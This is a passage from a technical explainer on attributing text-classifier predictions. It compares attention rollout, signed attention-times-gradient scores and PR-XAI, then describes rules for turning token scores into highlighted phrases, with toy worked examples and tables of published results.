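Rollout is far better than raw attention in the last layer, but raw attention in the first layer, where no mixing has happened yet, does almost as well as rollout through all six layers. Rollout's advantage also nearly disappeared on a sentiment classifier based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Abnar and Zuidema compared last-layer scores with input gradients on that classifier and found correlations of 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for attention flow.

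Rollout fixes the share of the residual connection at one half and ignores the value vectors and the other computations between attention layers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats the scores as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the network's internal vectors change. Attention flow has the same limitations and is much slower, since its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens.

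### Decoder-only models

Most large language models are decoder-only transformers, in which each position attends only to itself and the positions before it. Only the last position can attend to the whole text, so its attention row takes the place of the CLS row.

This restriction, the causal mask, distorts rollout. Suppose a three-token text passes through two layers, and each position divides its attention equally among the tokens available to it. Ignoring residual connections, the last position's rollout scores are 0.61 for the first token, 0.28 for the second and 0.11 for the third. The first token scores highest only because more positions can attend to it. Abnar and Zuidema warn of this bias towards early tokens and recommend correcting for the number of positions each token can reach.

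*AtMan* (2023) tests an adapted form of rollout on generative models. This form adds the target answer to the end of the prompt and collects attention only from the answer's positions. On SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, rollout had an average precision of 23.1 and an average recall of 53.4. AtMan's own method, which manipulates attention and measures the effect on the output, scored 73.7 and 93.4. On images, rollout produced large artefacts at the last two image patches, possibly because of the causal mask. Rollout also does not use the model's output probabilities, so the answer affects the scores only through its presence in the text.

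### No class and no sign

An ordinary attention weight doesn't depend on the class being explained. If the toy classifier's final vector θ changed to −θ, every piece of evidence would change sign and the logit would go from 0.45 to −0.45. The label would become "negative", but the attention weights, and therefore the heatmap, would stay the same. The medical coding classifiers described earlier partly avoid this problem by computing separate weights for each code. But those weights still can't show that a word counts against a code, because the softmax produces only positive numbers.

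Mylonas and colleagues tried using the raw scores from before the softmax, which can be negative. With the standard choice of heads, layers and row, their removal-test result for the BERT hate-speech classifier fell from 0.455 to 0.133, and many explanations contained only negative scores. This is unsurprising because, as with logits, adding the same amount to every raw score doesn't change the softmax output, so neither a score of zero nor the sign of a score has any special meaning.

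Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often attention weights mislead because they have no sign. They removed or masked the token with the largest weight and checked whether confidence in the predicted label fell. With raw attention, confidence rose for 31% of Yelp reviews and 28% of news articles. In those cases, the most prominent word in the heatmap had lowered the model's confidence in its prediction.

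### What the weights leave out

The toy classifier is simple enough that we can calculate how its attention weights relate to gradients and to deletion. The weight αᵢ is one kind of gradient, the derivative of the logit z with respect to the evidence vᵢ.

The derivative with respect to the raw score sᵢ is different. Raising sᵢ increases αᵢ at the rate αᵢ(1 − αᵢ) and lowers every other weight αⱼ at the rate αᵢαⱼ, because the weights must still sum to one. Multiplying these rates by the evidence and adding them up gives

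∂z/∂sᵢ = αᵢvᵢ − αᵢ(α₁v₁ + … + αₙvₙ) = αᵢ(vᵢ − z)

Deleting word i has a similar effect. Its term αᵢvᵢ disappears, and the remaining weights grow by a factor of 1/(1 − αᵢ) to sum to one again. The new logit is (z − αᵢvᵢ)/(1 − αᵢ), so the logit falls by

αᵢ(vᵢ − z)/(1 − αᵢ)

In the table, a negative number in the last column means that deleting the word raises the logit.

| Token | Attention weight | Weight × evidence | Derivative for raw score | Fall in logit if deleted |
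|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.05 | 0 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| dull | 0.20 | −0.40 | −0.49 | −0.61 |
| plot | 0.10 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| , | 0.30 | 0 | −0.14 | −0.19 |
| superb | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| acting | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Deleting the comma, which has the largest weight, raises the logit from 0.45 to 0.64. The comma contributes no evidence, but it takes 30% of the attention away from words whose evidence is positive on average. Deleting "superb" lowers the logit to −0.40 and changes the label to "negative", while deleting "dull" raises the logit to 1.06. Attention therefore ranks the comma first, but deletion ranks it third, well behind "superb" and "dull".

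Both formulas depend on vᵢ − z, the difference between a word's evidence and the weighted average of all the evidence. Attention is a good guide to the effect of deletion only if this difference has a similar size for every word. Deleting a word can raise the logit even if the word contributes positively to the sum. If the evidence of "acting" were 0.3 instead of 1, the logit would be 0.38. "Acting" would still contribute 0.03 to the sum, but deleting it would raise the logit slightly because its evidence would be below average.

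Lopardo and colleagues prove a more general version for a transformer with one layer and several heads. For a single head, in the toy's notation, the gradient with respect to the input vector xᵢ is

∂z/∂xᵢ = αᵢ · ∂vᵢ/∂xᵢ + αᵢ(vᵢ − z) · ∂sᵢ/∂xᵢ

The first term covers the word's effect on its own evidence, and the second covers its effect on the distribution of attention. Both contain αᵢ, so gradient scores and attention weights should correlate to some extent in a model this simple. Lopardo and colleagues caution that this may not hold in deeper networks. Their caution matters because Jain and Wallace disagree with Wiegreffe and Pinter about whether attention can serve as an explanation.

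They also derive a formula for LIME, in which a word's score in a long text is approximately 1.5 times the difference between αᵢvᵢ and what an unknown-word token would contribute in its place. If a word has no evidence, αᵢvᵢ is zero however large its attention weight is. In one of their example reviews, attention ranked "popular" first, but LIME and the gradient methods did not. Every method gave "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and gradient times input marked it as negative.

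In an LSTM or a deep transformer, removing a word also changes the evidence and raw scores of the other words, so finding the exact effect of the removal requires running the model again.

### Separators, punctuation and value vectors

Real classifiers also put large weights on commas. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) examines BERT's attention on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Early heads put much of their weight on the CLS marker, middle heads on separators, and deep heads on full stops and commas. These tokens often received more than half of a head's attention. Training BERT for a particular task doesn't necessarily change this. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) reports that some heads gave more weight to nouns, objects or negation words after such training, but that these weights were negligible next to those on the CLS marker and separators.

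A head may put weight on separators because its weights must sum to one even when the text contains nothing relevant to it. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) describes the hypothesis that this weight acts as a "no-op", an instruction to do nothing. Full stops and commas are almost as frequent as special markers such as separators, so they could serve the same purpose.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found evidence for this hypothesis. A head adds up the products αf(x), where α is the attention weight on a token and f(x) is the value vector computed from the token's vector x. A large weight on a very short value vector therefore adds almost nothing, and the residual connection carries the existing vector forward almost unchanged. In BERT, the rank correlation between α and the length of f(x) was −0.69 for separators, −0.34 for the CLS marker,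 −0.25 for full stops and commas, and only −0.06 for other tokens.

A comma is more harmful in the toy classifier, because the toy has no residual connection and the comma's weight dilutes the evidence from the other words. Special markers can also have their own functions. *Understanding the Behaviors of BERT in Ranking* (2019) tests BERT on ranking passages by relevance to a query. Removing the markers reduced ranking quality by 15%, because BERT uses them to separate the query from the passage. Common words such as "the" received as much attention as other words, but removing them had no effect.

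Kobayashi and colleagues propose scoring each token by the length of its weighted value vector, αf(x), instead of by the attention weight α alone. This greatly reduced the scores of markers and punctuation. It also reduced the scores of frequent words, because BERT gives them shorter value vectors but not consistently smaller weights. Applying the same correction to the toy example, with the size of the evidence standing in for the length of the value vector, gives "superb" 0.75, "dull" 0.40, "acting" 0.10 and the comma 0.

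Weighting attention by vector length never produces a negative score, so "dull" still appears to support the positive label. A long value vector may also point in a direction unrelated to the class. Liu and colleagues found that this weighting and raw attention were the two worst methods on their sign test. On two models that answer questions about images, each method failed in about 40% of cases.

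### Multiplying attention by its gradient

Multiplying each attention weight by the derivative of the chosen class's output with respect to that weight gives a score that has a sign and is specific to that class. In the toy example, the derivative of the logit with respect to αᵢ is vᵢ, so the product is αᵢvᵢ, the "weight × evidence" column. The comma's score drops to zero and the score for "dull" becomes negative. The product doesn't reproduce the −0.19 for deleting the comma, because the derivative is calculated as if each weight could change without affecting the others.

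Serrano and Smith used this product in their removal tests, and Liu and colleagues examined its factors separately to see which one matters. The table gives the share of cases in which the top-scored token had the opposite effect from the one its score indicated.

| Score | Yelp reviews | News articles | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
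| Attention × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Adding only the gradient's sign removes part of the error. Adding only its size helps at least as much, even though every score stays positive, probably because it moves words with little influence out of first place. Adding the full gradient nearly eliminates the error on these datasets.

The advantage is less clear in transformers. Liu and colleagues report that attention times gradient had an error rate 14 percentage points higher on transformer-based models than on models with a single attention layer. For BERT and two related models, Chrysostomou and Aletras instead measured the share of tokens they had to remove, highest scores first, before the label changed (lower is better).

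| Score | Film review sentences | News topics | Medical evidence | Reading comprehension | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Gradient times input | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Random order | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.54 |

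Multiplying by the gradient improved on attention for only one of the five datasets, and raw attention matched or beat both gradient methods on all of them. This is compatible with the result from Liu and colleagues, because they check the direction of a single token's effect, while the removal test depends on a ranking of many tokens. They also found that such rankings can score well even when the sign of the top token is wrong. Someone who only needs a list of influential words may therefore lose little by using raw attention, but identifying which words support the label requires a signed score.

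Chrysostomou and Aletras also changed the classifier itself, penalizing it during training when its attention differed from the scores of a standard keyword finder. For raw attention, this reduced the share of tokens needed to change the label on four of the five datasets, with little or no loss of accuracy. Only developers who can retrain the model can use this method, and the resulting explanations apply to the retrained classifier, not the original.

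### PR-XAI

Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht (2026), in *PR-XAI*, combine attention times gradient with a way of following it through the layers. They use PageRank, the algorithm that Google's founders developed to rank web pages by the links between them. The method has four steps:

1. For every layer and head, multiply each attention weight by its gradient, replace negative products with zero, and average over the heads.
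2. Build a graph with one node for each token at each level of the network. For "It is cute." in DistilBERT, six tokens (including markers) and seven levels make 42 nodes.
3. Connect the nodes of neighbouring levels in both directions, using the averages from the first step as the strengths of the links, and rescale the strengths into probabilities.
4. Imagine a walker who follows a link 85% of the time and jumps to a random node 15% of the time. A node's score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run.

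In PR-AG, a token can score highly through a chain of links even if its direct link to the CLS marker is weak. Azarkhalili and colleagues tested the method on BERT classifiers by masking the highest-scored 10% to 90% of tokens and averaging the drop in the predicted class's probability. PR-A is a version that uses attention without gradients, and AttCAT is an earlier method that combines the two.

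| Method | Short review sentences | IMDB film reviews | Yelp reviews | Amazon reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.401 | 0.350 | 0.409 | 0.434 | 0.393 |
| AttCAT | 0.405 | 0.371 | 0.431 | 0.427 | 0.387 |
| PR-A | 0.372 | 0.361 | 0.394 | 0.387 | 0.381 |
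| PR-AG | 0.412 | 0.380 | 0.437 | 0.443 | 0.402 |

PR-AG had the best result of the sixteen methods compared on four datasets, but its lead over the runner-up was always less than 0.01. Adding the graph to raw attention (PR-A) raises the score by 0.011 to 0.080, and adding the gradient as well (PR-AG) raises it by a further 0.019 to 0.056. Rollout does worse than raw attention on every dataset except IMDB, so combining layers is not enough to improve the scores.

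Azarkhalili and colleagues conclude that methods based only on attention consistently do worse than gradient-based methods, but their IMDB results contradict this. Rollout scored 0.354, higher than integrated gradients and three other gradient-based methods, which scored between 0.324 and 0.337.

In another experiment, they surrounded IMDB reviews with neutral sentences from unrelated web pages. A good explanation should still highlight the original review. With 100 to 200 extra tokens, PR-AG scored 0.71 on their measure of how well the top tenth of tokens stayed within the review, compared with 0.68 for AttCAT and 0.61 for raw attention. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on how the classifier reacts to masked text.

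On Yelp, a variant of LRP beat PR-AG by 0.443 to 0.437. Azarkhalili and colleagues suggest that Yelp reviews are difficult because they often mix praise and complaints. PageRank needs positive links, so PR-AG's first step discards negative products. This loses the sign that the gradient supplied, which may add to the difficulty. In the toy classifier, "dull" would receive a link strength of zero, the same as the comma.

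PR-AG also doesn't work on decoder-only models. With a causal mask, information moves only from earlier to later tokens, and Azarkhalili and colleagues expect later tokens to accumulate too much of the score. Abnar and Zuidema predict the opposite bias for rollout, so a correction designed for one method can't simply be applied to the other.

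## From word scores to spans

Gradient and attention methods give every token its own score, but moderators and medical coders read phrases. To highlight phrases, a developer needs one rule for scoring a phrase with given boundaries and another for choosing the boundaries. Combining several scores into one is called aggregation. Scores for pieces of words are first combined into word scores, which are then combined into span scores.

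### Joining the pieces of a word

*The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024) shows a sentence in which the tokenizer splits "unloading" into "un" and "##loading", where the hash marks show that the piece continues a word. Highlighting half a word isn't useful to readers, so the scores of the two pieces have to be combined into one.

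Researchers usually score a word by adding the attention weights of its pieces. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) take the CLS marker's row in BERT's next-to-last layer, leave out the weights on special markers, add up the weights of each word's pieces and average over the heads. Adding makes sense because attention weights are shares of a total, so the sum is the whole word's share. Without the markers, the remaining shares add up to less than one, by a different amount in each text, so anyone comparing scores between texts should first divide them by the new total.

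Adding the scores of a word's pieces also suits integrated gradients. Because the method satisfies completeness, the scores of all pieces in the input sum to the change in the classifier's output from the neutral input to the real one, so a word's total is its share of that change.

Adding the gradient norms of a word's pieces exaggerates the importance of words that the tokenizer splits, which are mostly names, slang and misspellings. Suppose a rare word has four pieces with a norm of 0.20 each, and a common word has one piece with a norm of 0.60. Adding gives the rare word 0.80 and ranks it first. Treating the gradients of the four pieces as one long vector gives a norm of √(4 × 0.20²) = 0.40, which ranks the rare word second.

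### Sum, mean and maximum

The toy text has three natural parts: "a dull plot", the comma and "superb acting". For each part, the table shows three scores based on the attention weights, along with the sum of the contributions, which are the "weight × evidence" values that gradient times input gives for this classifier.

| Span | Attention: sum | Attention: mean | Attention: maximum | Contributions: sum |
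|---|---|---|---|---|
| a dull plot | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| , | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| superb acting | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.85 |

Summed attention gives the same score to the phrase that counts most against the positive label and the phrase that counts most for it. With mean or maximum attention, the comma scores highest. Only the summed contributions separate the three spans in a way that matches how the classifier uses them.

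The tie comes partly from length. Attention weights are never negative, so adding a word to a span can't lower the sum, and the span with the highest sum is always the whole text. If a classifier spread its attention evenly over the six tokens, "a dull plot" would get 0.50 and "superb acting" 0.33 because one has three words and the other two. The mean favours short spans. No span can have a higher mean than the score of its highest-scoring word, so a search for the highest mean never needs to look beyond single words. The maximum favours long spans because they have more chances to include a high score, but this bias is weaker than the sum's.

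Signed scores avoid much of this because a word can lower the total. A search for the span with the highest sum of contributions doesn't need a fixed length, and a program can do it in one pass by keeping a running total and starting again whenever the total falls below zero. In the toy text, the total drops to −0.40 at "dull", restarts, and reaches 0.85 at "acting". Since "plot" and the comma contribute nothing, "plot , superb acting" also scores 0.85, and the program needs a rule that prefers the shorter span. Many tiny positive scores can cause a similar problem in a long text, where thirty function words at 0.01 each add 0.30 to a span.

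Summing contributions can also hide evidence, because positive and negative values cancel. The contributions in the whole toy text sum to 0.45, which looks like mild praise but combines 0.85 in favour and 0.40 against. A span with contributions of 0.40 and −0.40 would score zero, the same as the comma. Adding absolute values would show that such a span matters, but not whether it counts for or against the label. A display can show the positive and negative sums separately.

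The maximum can also be misleading when scores are signed. In "a dull plot", "dull" has a negative score and the other two words score zero, so the maximum is zero and doesn't reflect "dull". To find the strongest word in either direction, a developer should take the score with the largest absolute value and keep its sign.

*Exclusion and Inclusion* (2020) rejects all phrase scores from attention, on the grounds that attention doesn't show whether a word counts for or against a label and can't model interactions between words. That is too strict for a classifier like the toy example, where the summed weight is exactly the phrase's share of the weight in the final average, 35% for the two positions of "superb acting". But the phrase's effect on the label also depends on the evidence being averaged.

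### Why the parts need not add up to the whole

Even in the toy classifier, deleting a phrase has a different effect from the sum of deleting its words one at a time. Write A for the phrase's summed attention and C for its summed contribution. By the same reasoning as for a single word, deleting the phrase lowers the logit z by

(C − A · z) / (1 − A)

This gives −0.86 for "a dull plot" and 1.07 for "superb acting". The falls from deleting "superb" and "acting" separately add up to only 0.91. The formula uses the sums of the attention weights and of the contributions, not their means or maxima. For a classifier with this design, the two sums together determine the effect of deleting a span, and neither does so alone.

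Language adds a more serious complication, because one word can change what another means. Imagine a second toy classifier whose logit is g − 2ng, where g is 1 if the text contains "good" and n is 1 if it contains "not". The logit is 1 for "good", 0 for "not" and −1 for "not good". Here are four ways to score the two words:

| Method | "not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word alone | 0 | 1 | 1 |
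| Fall in logit when one word is removed | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Gradient times input | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Integrated gradients | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The phrase changes the logit by −1. Scoring each word alone gives the phrase the wrong sign, while removal and gradient times input count the interaction twice. Integrated gradients gets the total right, as completeness requires, but gives "good" a score of zero. A rule that highlights only high-scoring words would then mark "not" and leave out the word it negates.

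The total is correct only if the text contains nothing else. In a longer text, completeness applies to the sum over all the words, and the credit for an interaction can fall inside or outside a span. If the span is just "good", its score of zero reflects the "not" next to it.

*Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the same problem with "not interesting". Removing "interesting" makes the sentence less negative, so a removal method gives this positive word a negative score. Jin and colleagues conclude that a phrase's importance should not be the sum of its words' scores. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) uses a version of integrated gradients that scores pairs of words, and finds a large positive interaction in "painfully funny", although "painfully" may be negative by itself. It also finds that several negative adjectives describing the same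 noun interact positively. Each additional adjective then adds less negativity than it would alone, so summing their separate effects would overstate how negative the phrase is.

### Scoring a phrase directly

Some methods score the phrase itself. Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese proposed one based on gradients in 2021, called integrated directional gradients. Kamp and colleagues describe it as passing scores from words up to phrases through a constituency parse, which is a tree of nested phrases. The method has three steps:

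1. For each word and phrase in the tree, take the direction that moves its word vectors from the neutral input to the real one and leaves all other words still. Average the output's slope in this direction along the same path that integrated gradients uses.
2. Take the absolute value of each average, and divide by the total for the tree so that the results become shares of one.
3. Score a phrase by adding its own share to the shares of all the words and smaller phrases inside it.

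In the "not good" classifier, the average slope is −1 for "not", 0 for "good" and −0.71 for the phrase. The phrase's slope is the sum of the integrated-gradient scores (−1) divided by the length of the joint movement (√2). The shares are 0.59 for "not", 0 for "good" and 0.41 for the phrase, so "not good" scores 1.00, more than the 0.59 total for its two words.

However, that surplus doesn't prove that the classifier combines the words. In the first toy classifier, "superb acting" gets a share of its own even when attention is fixed and the two words contribute independently. The scores also have no sign, because the second step takes absolute values. The method lets a phrase count for more than its words, but measuring an interaction requires a different calculation.

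Jin and colleagues define such a calculation. They score a phrase by the average change in the output when they mask it, and they vary its surroundings so that the score doesn't depend on one particular sentence:

score(phrase) = average over sampled contexts of [output with the phrase − output with the phrase masked]

To score "very" in "The film is very interesting", for example, the method draws alternative neighbouring words from a language model, masks "very" in each version and averages the resulting changes in the classifier's output. The interaction between two parts of a phrase is the phrase's score minus the scores of the parts. With the logits of the second toy classifier, this gives −1 − 0 − 1 = −2, the coefficient of the product in its formula. Testing ten phrases in twenty contexts each takes 400 runs of the classifier, while a gradient takes one backward pass.

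Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, reduce the number of runs by scoring whole sentences first and splitting only the most important ones into phrases, then words. With leave-one-out, one of their scoring methods, the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of units. But because low-scoring sentences are not split, a decisive phrase in one of them never gets its own score.

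### Top words and fixed windows

So far the spans were given. To compare rules for finding them, take an invented text of eight words with these saliency scores, all positive as gradient norms would be:

| Word | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

A top-k rule keeps the k words with the highest scores, wherever they are. With k = 3 it selects words 3, 4 and 7, which form a two-word span and a single word. With k = 2 it drops word 7, and with k = 4 it adds word 5, whose score is only a third of word 7's.

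The right k is hard to know in advance. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, found earlier studies that fixed it at values from 1 to 11. Other studies kept every word above a fixed score such as 0.1, but scores tend to shrink as texts get longer. The average attention weight always shrinks, since it is 1/n in a text of n tokens. That average is 0.17 in the six-token toy text and would be 0.01 in a 100-token review, where a threshold of 0.1 might leave no words.

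A fixed window gives a single unbroken span. The rule adds up the scores in every run of k adjacent words and keeps the run with the highest total. For k = 3, the totals are:

| Words | 1–3 | 2–4 | 3–5 | 4–6 | 5–7 | 6–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.30 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The window over words 3 to 5 has the highest score. A program can compute each window's sum from the previous one by subtracting the score of the word that leaves and adding the score of the word that enters. Because all windows have the same length, there is no length bias, and the sum and the mean select the same window. But the fixed length also forces the highlight to include word 5, which has a low score, and leave out the high-scoring word 7. The margin over words 2 to 4 is only 0.05, so a small change in the scores could move the highlight.

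Jain and colleagues use both rules to extract text, then train a second classifier on it. They set k as a share of each document, from 10% to 30%, close to the share that people marked in the datasets that have such marks. For film reviews averaging 728 tokens, 30% is about 218 tokens. A single window of that size is roughly the length of a long paragraph, while the top-k rule could scatter the same number of tokens across the whole review.

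Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, describe a rule that covers the ground between these two. It chooses the set of words that maximizes

(sum of the selected words' scores) + r × (number of adjacent selected pairs)

subject to a limit on the number of words. In the example with a limit of three, words 3, 4 and 7 score 1.60 + r because they include one adjacent pair. Words 3 to 5 score 1.30 + 2r because they include two. The scattered selection wins if r is below 0.30 and the unbroken one wins if r is above it, so a single number controls how much a developer is willing to pay for continuity. Guerreiro and Martins use a smoothed version of this problem inside a classifier that learns its own word scores, but the formula works with saliency scores too.

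### Chunks from a parser

Span boundaries can also come from grammar. Kamp and colleagues (2024) use a chunker, a program that divides a sentence into short phrases that don't overlap, and treat each punctuation mark as a separate span. A span counts as highlighted if it contains at least one of the top-k words. The toy text's three parts are the kind of spans this method produces. When words are ranked by attention, the rule highlights only the comma at k = 1, the comma and "superb acting" at k = 2, and the whole text at k = 3.

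This rule usefully ignores small differences within a phrase. Two methods may both identify "the ships" as important but give the higher score to different words, and the chunk rule treats their choices as the same. Kamp and colleagues doubt whether summing or averaging scores within a phrase is sensible, because some methods systematically give higher scores to determiners such as "the" and others to nouns. A sum or mean would carry these biases into the phrase's score.

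But counting a chunk as highlighted when any one of its words is picked brings back length bias. If a method picked four words at random from a 24-word sentence, a one-word chunk would have a 17% chance of being highlighted, and a three-word chunk a 44% chance. The bias is limited in the 2024 study because its chunks are mostly short (an average input has 24.4 tokens and 15.3 chunks), but it would be larger with longer phrases.

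Monteiro Paes and colleagues control the length of phrases directly. Their algorithm uses a dependency parse, a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. It repeatedly cuts the tree until no part is longer than a set maximum, then rejoins some of the shortest parts. For a sentence about Beyoncé, it produces "Born", "and", "raised", "in Houston" and "she rose to fame in the late 1990s". Users can exclude punctuation from scoring. This would remove the comma from the toy's results, but it would also hide any real effect the comma has.

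Grouping words into grammatical phrases produces readable spans, but their boundaries don't depend on the classifier. If the classifier relies on one odd word within a phrase, the highlight covers the whole phrase and makes the reason for the prediction look more sensible than it is. An auditor looking for shortcuts should therefore see the word scores as well as the spans.

### Peaks above the mean

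Under Kamp and colleagues' 2023 rule, the number of words selected depends on the scores. The rule selects peaks, which are words that score higher than both neighbours and higher than the mean for the text. In the eight-word example, the mean is 0.256, and words 3 and 7 are peaks. Word 4 scores 0.55 but isn't a peak, because word 3 scores higher.

The rule picks one word from each region of high scores, so it adapts to texts with one reason or several. But it doesn't find where a region ends, and Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that it picks isolated words where people tend to mark phrases. It can also miss a region. If words 3 and 4 both scored 0.60, neither would be higher than both of its neighbours, so the rule would leave the strongest phrase in the text unmarked.

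One way to avoid highlighting isolated words is to combine peaks with chunks, as Kamp and colleagues did in 2024. The peak shows which phrase matters, and the chunker sets its boundaries. In the toy text, a peak at "superb" would highlight "superb acting".

Signed scores require a different threshold. Negative scores pull the mean down, so even weak positive words exceed it, and a mildly negative word between two strongly negative ones can count as a peak. Kamp and colleagues therefore recommend using the mean of only the positive scores. This change reduced the average number of words selected by integrated gradients from 7.3 to 3.5, close to the four that people marked. It had no effect for gradient norms, which are never negative.

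### The two-way cliff scan

Li, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *ToxiTrace*, needed whole spans because they worked with Chinese text. BERT models for Chinese usually treat each character as a token, but a toxic expression usually takes several characters, and a single character is often ambiguous. A top-k rule marks scattered characters that are hard to interpret. Li and colleagues expect the problem to be milder in languages such as English, where a token is often a whole word.

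Their algorithm, BiCSE, looks for steep rises and falls in the scores. It works as follows:

1. Calculate the mean score and the median size of the steps between neighbouring words.
2. Scan from left to right. Start a span at a word that scores above the mean and exceeds the word before it by more than the median step.
3. End the span at the edge of a cliff, which is a word followed by a drop larger than the median step and then by a drop no larger than that step.
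4. If the scores fall to the mean or below without such a cliff, end the span at the last word above the mean. Then continue the scan after the span.
5. Repeat the scan from right to left, and merge any overlapping spans.

In the eight-word example, the steps are 0.05, 0.50, 0.05, 0.40, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.35. Their median is 0.35, and the mean score is 0.256.

In a left-to-right scan, word 3 starts a span because its score is above the mean and 0.50 higher than word 2's. The score drops by only 0.05 at word 4, so the span continues. It then drops by 0.40 and by another 0.10 over the next two words, which meets the cliff test, so the span ends at word 4. Word 7 starts another span with a rise of 0.40. It is too near the end for the cliff test, which looks two words ahead, but word 8 is below the mean, so the span ends at word 7.

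In the scan from the right, word 7 is 0.35 higher than word 8. No span starts there because the difference equals the median step but doesn't exceed it. Word 4 is 0.40 higher than word 5, so it starts a span. The span ends with word 3 because the next drops are 0.50 and 0.05. This scan finds only words 3 to 4, and merging the results of both scans gives words 3 to 4 and word 7.

The second scan matters at the edges of a text. The left-to-right scan can't start a span at the first word because there is no earlier score to compare it with, but a scan from the right can reach that word. Unlike a simple threshold, the algorithm also requires a span to start with a steep rise. Scores that climb gradually above the mean and stay there may never rise by more than the median step in either direction, in which case the algorithm finds no span.

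BiCSE works on unsigned scores. To compute them, Li and colleagues multiply each coordinate of a token's vector by the matching coordinate of its gradient, then take the norm of the products. Gradient times input adds the products instead. With an ordinary classifier, BiCSE produced highlights closer to human-marked spans than selecting the top 15% of tokens did. Li and colleagues also use BiCSE during training, to provide hints to a language model that corrects the span boundaries.

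### Clustering pairs of words

When a task compares two texts, such as a claim and the evidence for it, a highlight in one text explains little without its counterpart in the other. Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023), in *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*, use the pair "Two women are running" and "Two men are walking". The label is "contradiction" because "two women" conflicts with "two men" and "are running" conflicts with "are walking". They want each span to be a series of consecutive words that is meaningful on its own, since a group of arbitrary tokens would mean little to a reader.

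In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) start from scores for pairs of words, one from each text. They obtain these scores from attention, from a gradient method that works on attention links, or from Shapley values. For attention, they take the most important head in the last layer and average its weights from the first word to the second and from the second to the first.

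The words then become the nodes of a graph, and the pair scores become the strengths of the links. The Louvain algorithm divides the nodes into communities with strong links inside them and weak links between them. It starts with each word in its own community and moves words one at a time as long as this improves the division. It then treats each community as a single node and repeats the process. Within a community, neighbouring words from the same text form a span.

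Suppose the running and walking example has these pair scores:

| | Two | men | are | walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| women | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| are | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| running | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The best division has two communities. One links "Two women" to "Two men", with an average pair score of (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.60)/4 = 0.325. The other links "are running" to "are walking", with an average of 0.25. Nobody had to choose the number or length of the spans, which is useful because important spans vary so much in length. When Ray Choudhury and colleagues asked people to mark the largest meaningful spans, the average length ranged from 2.5 to 6.5 tokens, depending on the kind of relation.

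Averaging should keep long spans from scoring higher just because they are long. Sun and colleagues describe the score as an average over pairs, but their printed formula divides by the number of words. Both methods give the same result in this example, which has four pairs and four words. Two three-word spans have nine pairs but only six words, so dividing by the number of words would make the score 1.5 times the average.

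Averaging also lowers the scores of strongly linked words. "Women" and "men" have a score of 0.60, but their spans get only 0.325 because the average includes weaker pairs such as "Two" and "men". The rule also has to put every word in a community, including words that the classifier hardly used. Sun and colleagues suggest that such words explain why removing these spans changed predictions less than removing the same number of individually chosen tokens.

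Researchers have since used the method as one step in larger systems. *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework* (2024) extracts span pairs this way for a system that writes explanations in prose, and Sun labels each pair with the relation between its spans, such as agreement or conflict. All these systems compare two texts. A film review is a single text, so the method would need links between words within it, and the published tests don't show how well that would work.

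### Matching the rule to the score

The toy text shows how much a rule's result depends on the scores it receives. This table applies the same five rules to the attention weights and to the signed contributions:

| Rule | Attention weights | Signed contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Top two words | "," and "superb" | "superb" and "acting" |
| Best window of two | ", superb" | "superb acting" |
| Chunk with the top word | "," | "superb acting" |
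| Peaks above the mean | "dull" and "," | "superb" |
| Cliff scan | ", superb" | "superb acting" |

A better boundary rule can't correct a misleading word score, and none of the rules removes the comma from the attention results. The peak rule makes these results worse, because the comma's weight of 0.30 stops "superb", at 0.25, from being a peak. The only real word the rule then selects is "dull", which counts against the label.

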